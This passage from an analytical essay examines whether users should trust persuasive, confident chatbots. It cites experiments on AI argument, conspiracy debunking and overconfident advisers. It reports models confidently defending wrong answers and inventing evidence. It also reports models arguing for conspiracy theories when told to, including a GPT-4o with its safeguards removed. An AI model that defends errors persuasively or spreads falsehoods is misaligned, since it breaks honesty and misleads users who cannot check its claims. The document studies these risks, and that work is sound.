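Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject firm enough to judge the experts by. Many statements in the experts' arguments are *esoteric*, meaning the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. The novice is also poorly equipped to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. This makes it hard for an argument to justify the novice *directly*, because the novice would need good grounds for accepting both its premises and the step from them to the conclusion.

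An argument can still give a novice *indirect* grounds for believing one expert over another. Suppose one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers back. The novice cannot assess the answers but can see who has them. The best explanation may be that the first expert knows more, and someone who knows more is more likely to be right. Goldman treats this advantage in debate as a sign of expertise, not proof. He trusts quick, smooth replies even less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for that manner.

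The inference depends on knowledge being the best explanation of a good performance. How much a convincing defence is worth as evidence can be written as a ratio:

P(convincing defence | answer right) / P(convincing defence | answer wrong).

Imagine a human expert who is right 90% of the time and can convincingly defend 80% of their right answers but only 20% of their wrong ones. A right answer is four times as likely as a wrong one to get a convincing defence, so hearing one raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to about 97%. Suppose a chatbot is also right 90% of the time, but can convincingly defend 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Its right answers are only about 1.06 times as likely as its wrong ones to get a convincing defence, so hearing one raises the chance only to about 90.5%. A user who treats the chatbot's defence like the expert's will give it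 far too much weight.

These figures are invented, but an experiment by Jones and colleagues points in the same direction. Either a person or GPT-5 argued against participants' answers. On the last question, human advisers persuaded participants 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 did so 78% and 63% of the time. Being persuaded was therefore a better sign of truth when the adviser was human, although the difference between the two gaps (32 and 15 percentage points) was not statistically significant. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they argued for a false answer they had initially rejected.

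Magnus's point about expert style also applies to argument, since a model can learn both from text alone. Training may further weaken the link between skill at arguing and knowledge. If human raters do mark down expressions of uncertainty, as DeVilling also argues, RLHF rewards a confident manner, somewhat like the market Brewer describes.

Goldman's novice can learn from comparing two experts because he hears them answer each other, but a chatbot's user normally hears only one side. Only the user argues against the chatbot, and winning an argument against a novice is not a sign of expertise. No expert is there to answer the story about the tolls on the guidebook's behalf. The speed of a reply doesn't help the user judge it either, because the chatbot answers within seconds whether it is right or wrong.

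So we can't infer expertise from good argument when a model can argue about as well for false answers as for true ones, and when nobody competent is arguing back. The inference could hold for a model that tests had shown to be clearly worse at defending its errors than its correct answers. Goldman himself thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, since a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check. For example, few people can now verify a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to.

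### A speaker with nothing to lose and many listeners

A guide who misremembers a date is mildly embarrassed when the mistake comes out, but one who invented a story about tolls to protect the date would look much worse. Knowing this gives people a reason to stop defending a claim once they begin to doubt it. Inventing a good defence also takes some effort and knowledge. These deterrents don't apply to a chatbot, which can produce a defence in seconds and has no reputation that it cares about losing. The company behind it may lose customers, but only if they discover the error, and the defence makes that less likely.

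A mistaken guide also misleads one tour group at a time. If a million people asked a chatbot for the bridge's opening date and it answered 1930 in 4% of its replies, 40,000 people would get the wrong year. Other errors may recur more consistently. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test in which models answered a graduate economics exam in five rounds. Adding an irrelevant passage to the questions cut accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, and how consistently a misled model gave the same answer across rounds depended on how it reasoned. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, asking again will seem to confirm it.

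Asking a friend who used the same chatbot is little better. Goldman shows why with a calculation about two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim H. Their agreement supports H to the extent of

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does and H true) / P(Y believes H | X does and H false)].

A second person's belief in a claim adds no evidence if that person would follow the first just as often when the claim is false as when it is true. Suppose two people, judging independently, are each nine times as likely to believe a claim when it is true as when it is false. Starting from even odds, one believer would make the claim 90% likely, and two would make it almost 99% likely. If the second merely repeats the first, the figure stays at 90%, however many others do the same. Two friends who both repeat one model's answer may be close to this case, since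 both would have gone wrong together. Defended errors make this harder to spot, because each friend can give reasons and so sounds like someone who has thought about it independently.

### A reason gives the critic something to attack

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can rely on their beliefs only if others remain free to try to refute them. In that spirit, one can object that a defended error is easier to expose than a plain one. A chatbot that answers "1930" and adds "because the two halves of the arch met that year" gives the user a reason to check as well as a date, and anyone who checks it will find that the arch still had no roadway. On this view, a chatbot that gave the wrong date without a reason would be more dangerous.

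The best evidence for the objection comes from Cohen and colleagues, who gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. When participants saw a wrong AI answer without an explanation, they rejected it and found the right one in 27.5% of cases, compared with 47.5% when they also saw the model's explanation. Explanations also raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. Each group had only 20 people, but the gain in overall accuracy was large, and the explanations clearly helped people catch errors in this study.

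The same team found no such benefit in a larger study of visual puzzles. People who saw written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance. In another experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a negligible difference that gives little support to either side.

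One result from Jones and colleagues supports both sides. In the study with 420 students, some never learned the correct answers during the session. On the four questions before the last, the assistant's bare messages persuaded 25% of these students when true and 32% when false, so they could not tell which to believe. In conversation, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Argument helped the students sort true answers from false ones, as Mill would have hoped, but it also raised the share who accepted a falsehood from 32% to 48%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reasons can improve people's judgement and still leave them with more false beliefs when the machine is wrong.

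If users accept 80 of the 100 defended errors, they must later catch 55% of those to be left with 36 false beliefs, the same number that plain errors leave. For the objection to hold, reasons would therefore have to raise the catch rate from 40% to 55%, instead of lowering it to 15% as in the table.

### Which listeners can use the reasons

Whether that happens depends largely on whether listeners can check the speaker's reasons independently. A law school logic question contains everything needed to judge an explanation of it, so a careful reader can find the faulty step. A sentence about a pattern of shapes is probably harder to check against the picture. A reader can easily check a reason that cites a court decision, but only by leaving the chat to look in a source such as a legal database.

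Jones and colleagues also found that true arguments beat false ones mainly when people already felt sure of their own answer. In the first conversations of two experiments, which were about questions of this kind, the assistant persuaded people 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions where the same people were least sure, the advantage disappeared, and in one of the experiments falsehoods did slightly better, at 82% against 76%. This is a problem for the objection, because people mostly consult a chatbot about things they don't know. People who said in a questionnaire that they enjoyed thinking hard were best at resisting persuasion.

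It also helps to have evidence that the chatbot did not write. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with different kinds of help from a model, on cases where the model was fairly unsure. Showing them only the evidence the model had found, along with search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Other forms of help led to overreliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who judged claims against evidence reported using the AI's explanations in 55.5% of cases when the system was right and 48.1% when it was wrong, so they seem to have noticed some bad explanations, but not many.

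Mill was thinking of public argument, where one good critic can expose an error for everybody. If a newspaper printed the story about the tolls, a retired engineer might write in, and thousands of readers would learn the truth. A chatbot tells the story privately, perhaps in slightly different words each time, so each user has to be their own critic. Even the lawyer in the Mata case did not catch the invented decisions.

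## The case for a persuasive machine that is usually right

If a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, users lose something whenever they reject one of those 900. A visitor who believes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930 and rejects a chatbot's correct answer of 1932 ends up with the same false belief as someone whom a chatbot misled into believing 1930. Such losses may be common. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant's bare messages usually failed to persuade students who got no feedback, even when the messages were true.

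On this view, developers should make errors rarer instead of making every answer less convincing. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, gets 98 right, and convinces users half the time. Users would form 49 true beliefs and one false one. If it convinced them 90% of the time, they would form about 88 true beliefs and 1.8 false ones. If the model instead hedged everything or argued badly, users would lose about 39 true beliefs and avoid less than one false one.

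### When persuasion pays

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how bad a false belief is. Let *p* be the share of a chatbot's answers that are right. Count the benefit of a true belief as 1 and the harm of a false belief as *k*, and assume that a user who rejects an answer is no better or worse off than before. Now suppose that better arguments raise the share of answers users accept by *d*, equally for right and wrong answers. For each answer given, users gain on average *dp* true beliefs and *d*(1 − *p*) false ones, so the net benefit is

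*d* × [*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)].

This is positive when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *k*.

At 90% accuracy, persuasion benefits users on balance as long as a false belief does less than nine times as much harm as a true belief does good. At 98% accuracy, the limit is 49 times. The size of *d* affects how much users gain or lose, but not whether they gain or lose. So under these assumptions, if a little persuasion benefits users, more persuasion benefits them more.

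*k* depends on what the user does with the answer. For someone settling a bet about the bridge, it may be close to 1. For a lawyer looking for precedents, it could easily be above 9, because a lawyer who misses a genuine precedent can often cite another but may face sanctions for filing an invented one.

At 50% accuracy the limit drops to 1, so a chatbot that gets the dates of obscure footbridges right half the time should be persuasive about them only if the harm of believing a wrong date is smaller than the benefit of believing the right one. That condition is hard to meet, because someone who remains unconvinced can still look the date up.

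A chatbot with an overall accuracy of 90% can still face questions on which persuasion does more harm than good. Imagine 800 easy questions on which it is always right and 200 hard ones on which it is right half the time, and suppose a false belief does three times as much harm as a true belief does good (*k* = 3). If persuasion raises acceptance of its answers by 20 percentage points on every question, it adds 160 true beliefs on the easy questions. On the hard ones it adds 20 true beliefs and 20 false ones, for a net loss of 40. The total gain is 120, but persuasion on the easy questions alone would have gained 160. A chatbot that could tell the two sets apart should therefore argue persuasively on the easy questions and hold back on the hard ones, though hedging on right answers would also do some harm.

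The formula also assumes that persuasion raises acceptance of errors no more than acceptance of right answers, which is false if a defence makes people check less. In the earlier illustration, defending 100 errors left 68 false beliefs instead of 36. If the same arguments raised acceptance of the 900 right answers from 60% to 80%, users would gain 180 true beliefs and 32 extra false ones. Persuasion would then do more good than harm only if *k* was below about 5.6. That limit falls to 2.7 if the 34 false reasons that users might also pick up are each counted as being as harmful as a wrong answer.

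More generally, if persuasion adds *d*<sub>R</sub> to the acceptance of right answers and *d*<sub>W</sub> to the lasting acceptance of wrong ones, it pays when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *k* × (*d*<sub>W</sub> / *d*<sub>R</sub>).

The ratio *d*<sub>W</sub> / *d*<sub>R</sub> is something experiments can estimate.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can move people toward the truth comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment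 and 12.3 points more in the second. Two months after the first experiment, the effect had not measurably faded.

The model's arguments were also accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Even if misleading claims count as false, the break-even value of *k* is 124.

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had left stray rows in the public dataset. The finding still looks sound. In September Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses and the same fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch that he and his students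 had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 presidential election. A dialogue in which a model answered each person's own claim lowered their confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect did. This study is the strongest support for the view, because it compares a machine that is both correct and persuasive with one that is only correct.

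Arguments have less effect when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Dialogues with a language model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points relative to an irrelevant chat, and about 6 relative to a fixed list of the known facts. Evidence that the effect carried over to later events was mixed.

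After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts than it had with older theories and more on how much remained unknown and the need for patience. A machine can therefore persuade people without sounding certain of everything, and honestly admitting what isn't known can be an argument against a false belief.

### The same machine arguing the other way

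In all these experiments the model argued for the better-supported side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 3,996 Americans in total, that tested whether a model would be as persuasive when arguing for the worse-supported side. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers instructed a model to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checks classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

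In the first study, the researchers removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o. Its arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and its arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects, at 12.9 and 11.9 points. Differences this small could easily arise by chance, so the assumption that persuasion works equally well for truth and falsehood seems about right here. People also rated the arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more new information, when the model argued for the theory.

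Arguing for the truth worked better than arguing against it in some respects. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, debunking a theory made people much more willing to post against it, while promotion made them only slightly more willing, if at all, to post in its favour. A correction straight after the conversation more than reversed the effect of the false arguments. But participants learned then that the model had misled them, and an ordinary user who believes a confident error gets no such notice.

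In the third study, standard GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at debunking, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but when asked to promote a theory it raised belief by only 4.6 points, partly because it declined to make the case in about 15% of conversations. If changes in belief can stand in for acceptance, *d*<sub>W</sub> / *d*<sub>R</sub> fell to about 0.4, which at 90% accuracy raises the break-even value of *k* from 9 to about 22.

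This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much such an instruction would reduce ordinary mistakes. A model told to be truthful can leave out claims it can identify as false, but if it has the wrong date for a footbridge, the instruction won't help it correct the date. The remaining 4.6 points also came largely from true statements that the model selected or arranged misleadingly, much as the true remark about tolls made 1930 look right.

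Newer models differed widely in the fourth study, where they were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when debunking one. Gemini 3 Pro was better at debunking, and Grok 4 was about equally good at both. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So whether a model is more persuasive when it argues for the truth depends a good deal on how its developer trained it.

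### Against paid human persuaders

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and a quiz shows whether people choose right answers, which a belief scale does not. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by steering them to an assigned answer. The assigned answer was right about half the time.

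When Claude argued for a correct answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for human persuaders. When the answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the humans. Claude's advantage was therefore about three times as large for wrong answers.

The table gives the share of questions that quiz takers got right. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and show what that share would be if people responded the same way to a persuader who was right 90% or 50% of the time.

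| Persuader | Argues for right answer | Argues for wrong answer | Right 90% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 76.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 79.7% | 68.8% |

The more persuasive adviser is clearly the better one at 90% accuracy, but at 50% it is worse than no adviser. In a quiz like this, *k* is 1 because a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains. Claude would be better than no adviser if it were right more than 55% of the time, and better than the human persuaders if it were right more than about 62% of the time. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for falsehoods, so it would have to be right more than about 68% of the time to help.

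These figures slightly overstate how persuasive false advice was compared with true advice. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so true advice could help on only 30% of the questions, while false advice could do damage on the other 70%. Claude's true arguments removed about 41% of the wrong answers, and its false ones removed about 22% of the right ones. True arguments had no such advantage in the conspiracy experiments, perhaps because those recruited people who were unsure. Jones and colleagues likewise found that true arguments lost their advantage on the questions people were least sure about, and other experiments with repeated advice have found little advantage for true advice.

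The quiz results also weaken the claim that more persuasion is always better. Quiz takers rejected only about 11% of Claude's correct advice but 54% of its wrong advice, so further persuasion could raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers much more than the rate for right ones. If Claude had persuaded them to accept everything, then at 90% accuracy they would have accepted about 10 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones in every 100. That would be worthwhile only if *k* were below 1.9.

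It is also unclear whether hedging makes a persuader much less effective. Liu and colleagues found in the chats that Claude's greater use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for part of its advantage over human persuaders, but how often a persuader hedged did not predict whether people complied. The analysis was exploratory and only counted words, so it does not show what happens when someone hedges the answer itself.

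### What persuasiveness does to accuracy

The argument so far assumes that *p* stays fixed as the machine becomes more convincing, but the main evidence against the view suggests that it may not. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers used 19 models to try to change people's opinions on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

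The most effective prompt told models to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the facts prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. The odds that a claim was accurate therefore fell from about 3.5:1 to about 1.6:1. For a listener who took every claim at face value, the break-even *k* would fall by more than half.

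The number of claims matters as well as their accuracy. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 across all conditions.

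Falsehoods do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Persuasiveness rose with the number of claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. Training open models to imitate earlier successful conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness unchanged, so a developer who watched accuracy closely might be able to avoid the trade-off.

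The facts prompt does not always make a model more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested it on newer models with 19,145 people and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less persuasive. These studies also concern political opinion, where the model starts with a conclusion and looks for support. A chatbot answering a question about a bridge has no assigned side, so its accuracy may suffer less when its developer trains it to be convincing.

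Even a modest loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit, though. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, its users accept 60% of its answers, and *k* is 3. If new training raised acceptance to 80%, users would be better off only if accuracy stayed above about 86%.

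## The case that listeners learn whom to trust

So far, this report has treated the share of answers that users accept as depending only on how persuasive the chatbot is, but users also learn from experience. Someone who repeats a chatbot's claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930, and hears a friend correct it, will probably be slower to believe the chatbot next time. If most users learn like this, overconfidence is partly self-correcting, because a chatbot that makes many confident errors will lose influence. Psychologists have tested this idea on human advisers and witnesses, and found that it holds under some conditions but fails under others that are common in everyday life.

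### Trust without gullibility

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental checks against being misinformed. Other people know useful things, but their interests differ from the listener's, and they sometimes gain by misleading. If listeners could not guard against this, listening might not be worth the risk. Yet people communicate all the time, so they presumably judge whom to trust well enough for speakers and listeners to benefit on average.

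Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still loosely monitor everyone's path and pay closer attention to anyone who looks distracted or aggressive.

This view conflicts with work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggesting that people automatically believe what they are told and question it only afterwards. Gilbert's team showed people statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When people were distracted from the signal "false", they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father",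 they found no automatic acceptance.

Vigilant listeners consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. At 16 months, children notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and by three they prefer informants who have been accurate before. Adults, however, are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even lies told by three-year-olds. Vigilance therefore probably depends more on track records and background knowledge than on reading a speaker's manner.

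Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, later extended the defence to mass persuasion. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarizes his evidence that propaganda, advertising and religious campaigns mostly fail, because people doubt new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. This evidence is less reassuring about the questions people usually ask a chatbot. Someone who has never heard of a particular footbridge, for example, has no existing belief that a wrong date would contradict.

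### Why it makes sense to heed confidence

People often treat a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right, a habit called the *confidence heuristic*. It can be a good way to use other people's knowledge. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has told her that the Thai place is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either option. If Ava sounds surer, Ben does well to go along with her, even if she never mentions her sister. The heuristic works when both people express confidence in proportion to their evidence and want the same outcome. A buyer has little reason to trust a used-car dealer's confidence, because the dealer wants a sale.

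Pulford and colleagues tested whether people with better evidence are more confident and more persuasive. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. In each main trial, one student had a police-style composite picture that closely resembled one of the suspects, and the other had a picture that resembled none of them. They could talk for up to two minutes without seeing each other's picture, and they earned most if both chose the right face. The student with good evidence persuaded the other on 61% of trials, and the student with poor evidence did so on 32%. In a second experiment, where 82 students compared the sizes of shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%.

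A third experiment gave similar results whether the pairs talked face to face or typed messages from separate rooms, so the heuristic does not depend on a confident voice or expression. Students with good evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. Students who suggested an answer first, as a chatbot almost always does, also tended to persuade their partners, whether their own evidence was good or poor.

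In these experiments, deferring to the more confident person usually led to the better choice. The experiments did not vary confidence separately from evidence, however, so they don't show how much confidence contributed by itself. Confidence can also be informative in criminal cases. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when the police run a line-up properly, witnesses who are highly confident in their first identification of a suspect are surprisingly accurate.

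A confident tone may also be informative because the speaker has something to lose. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that people who speak more confidently commit themselves more strongly to what they say. If their claim proves unreliable, they lose more, often in reputation, which gives listeners a reason to believe them.

A simple calculation shows how such a price could keep speakers honest. Suppose that sounding sure, instead of hedging, is worth *g* to a speaker because listeners are more likely to follow the advice. A speaker who sounds sure and is wrong loses *L* if the listener finds out and blames the speaker. Let *p* be the chance that the speaker is right, *d* the chance that an error comes to light, and *t* the chance that the listener then traces it to the speaker. Sounding sure pays when

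*g* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *t* × *L*.

If *g* is 1, *L* is 20, half of all errors are discovered and listeners always trace them to the speaker, then sounding sure benefits only speakers who are more than 90% likely to be right. A sure tone is therefore good evidence that a speaker is right. If only one error in 20 is discovered, sounding sure benefits anyone with any chance of being right, so a listener can infer almost nothing from it.

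### When confident speakers turn out to be wrong

Listeners can miss overconfidence even when they see how the advice turned out. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of a set of stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other made the same predictions with 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80%, for example, where the first said 65%. Both were right on 18 of the 24 stocks. Yet two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In one of the experiments, the extra confidence also led students to think this adviser had been right more often.

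Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, offer a more charitable explanation. Whenever the two advisers were right, the overconfident one had given the higher figure and so came closer to what happened. A student who compared them stock by stock would have found the overconfident adviser closer 18 times. Sah and colleagues add that people may not notice overconfidence of only 15 points. If so, users might also miss the overconfidence of a chatbot that states everything as certain and is right 90% of the time, since the gap is only 10 points.

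A blatant mistake can reverse the preference for confident witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments for *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes them in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half the versions the witness made a mistake about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students who read no mistake found the sure witness more credible, but those who read the mistake found the uncertain one more credible.

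In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what each had been doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible. These results support the *calibration hypothesis*, that listeners penalize a confident speaker once they learn that the speaker was wrong.

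MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, explain how this fits with the confidence heuristic. They think people assume a speaker's confidence is a valid guide until evidence shows how well it matches the speaker's accuracy. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, whom people believed depended on whether a witness's confidence had been justified, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

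### What happens without feedback

In the witness experiments, the researchers pointed out the error to everyone. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when people have to find errors themselves. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs and could revise each guess after hearing from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either sure (95% on average) or unsure (30%), and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants learned the true weight after each one. Afterwards, they rated their adviser's credibility out of five. Sure advisers got 4.00 if they had been right and 2.23 if they had been wrong, while unsure advisers got 3.67 and 2.84.

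Confident errors therefore damaged an adviser's reputation more than hesitant ones did, but they did not clearly reduce the adviser's influence more. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far people moved from their own guess towards the adviser's, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it. Inaccurate advisers had less influence than accurate ones (0.54 versus 0.84), but how sure they had sounded made no reliable difference.

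A second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. Some people learned for free whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a lottery ticket for a $100 prize. The table shows the average influence of right and wrong advisers combined.

| Feedback about the adviser | Sure adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
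| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Among people who got no feedback, advisers who were wrong all five times had as much influence as advisers who were right all five times.

People also checked confident advisers less often. When feedback cost a ticket, they bought it for an average of 0.63 photographs out of five if the adviser was confident, and 1.58 if the adviser was unsure. In the calculation above, a confident tone therefore lowers *d*, the chance that an error comes to light.

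### When uncertainty makes a speaker more convincing

Listeners sometimes prefer advice that admits uncertainty, even before they have caught an error. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies in which 17,615 people made predictions for money, mostly about sport, and then saw another forecast, which came from a statistical model in ten of the studies. Some people saw only a best guess, such as that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the forecast when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

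A machine can therefore express uncertainty without losing influence, at least when it makes forecasts. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may not seem credible, and that a forecast given as a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. Both reasons are weaker for settled facts. People don't expect a forecaster to know a football score in advance, but many would think less of a guide who said that the bridge opened "between 1925 and 1940".

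The effect of confidence also depends on the listener. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert, unless the situation seemed highly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. A chatbot that states every date flatly doesn't show this variation.

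Thoughtful people are not necessarily safe. One of Price and Stone's experiments suggested that students who enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. The findings do not strictly conflict, because someone can enjoy thinking and still fall for a tempting wrong answer.

### Whether users can correct for a machine

Users can learn from a chatbot's mistakes only if they find out about them and trace them to the chatbot. For its tone to be informative before users have caught any mistakes, false confidence must also be penalized.

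Users may rarely discover a chatbot's errors. Suppose a chatbot is right 98 times in 100, and users check its answers as often as people in the weight-guessing study paid to check a confident adviser, about one time in eight. A user who asks 100 questions will check 12 or 13 answers. If the errors are scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly one in four. If users checked as often as people in the study checked unsure advisers, the chance would be about one in two. Users may do better by checking the answers that look doubtful, but they have little reason to doubt an error that is stated confidently.

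A user who finds no errors in a dozen checks will conclude, correctly on the whole, that the chatbot is reliable. But the conclusion may not hold for obscure subjects, where errors are more common and harder to check. Sperber and colleagues note that trust should ideally depend on the topic, but that this takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. A user who has found a chatbot accurate on famous bridges may then believe its wrong answers about footbridges.

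An error is easier in some ways to trace to a chatbot than to a person. A chat leaves a written record, and a widely used product has a public reputation, so a lawyer who has never opened ChatGPT may know about the Mata case. But one product name can cover several models, and users cannot always tell which one they are using. In the "seventeen" video, the voice mode misidentified its own model. Users may also blame an error on how they worded the question, or hear a false date from a friend and never learn that it came from a chatbot.

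Even a user who traces the error correctly may not be able to use the discovery well. People in the witness experiments could believe the other witness instead, but someone who comes to trust a chatbot less will discount all its flat statements equally, including the 98 in 100 that are right. If the chatbot's tone varied with its accuracy, users could learn which tone to trust.

The penalty for false confidence is the hardest condition to meet. People fake confidence too, and Van Zant (2021) notes that social pressures can make advisers' advice differ from their private judgements. But a person who fakes confidence risks a reputation they care about. A current chatbot probably has nothing to lose, so *L* is zero for the program itself. Its developer could penalize confident errors during training, which would have a somewhat similar effect, but users couldn't easily tell whether it had worked.

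### Honest non-signals

Maynard offers a more general explanation of why human vigilance might fail with chatbots. He calls features such as fluency and helpfulness *honest non-signals*. They are honest because the model really does write fluently and give helpful replies, but they are non-signals because they don't show what they would show in a person. Someone who can explain the history of bridge tolls in clear paragraphs has usually taken the trouble to learn about it, and someone who patiently answers ten follow-up questions usually means well. A language model can easily produce the same text whether or not its facts are right.

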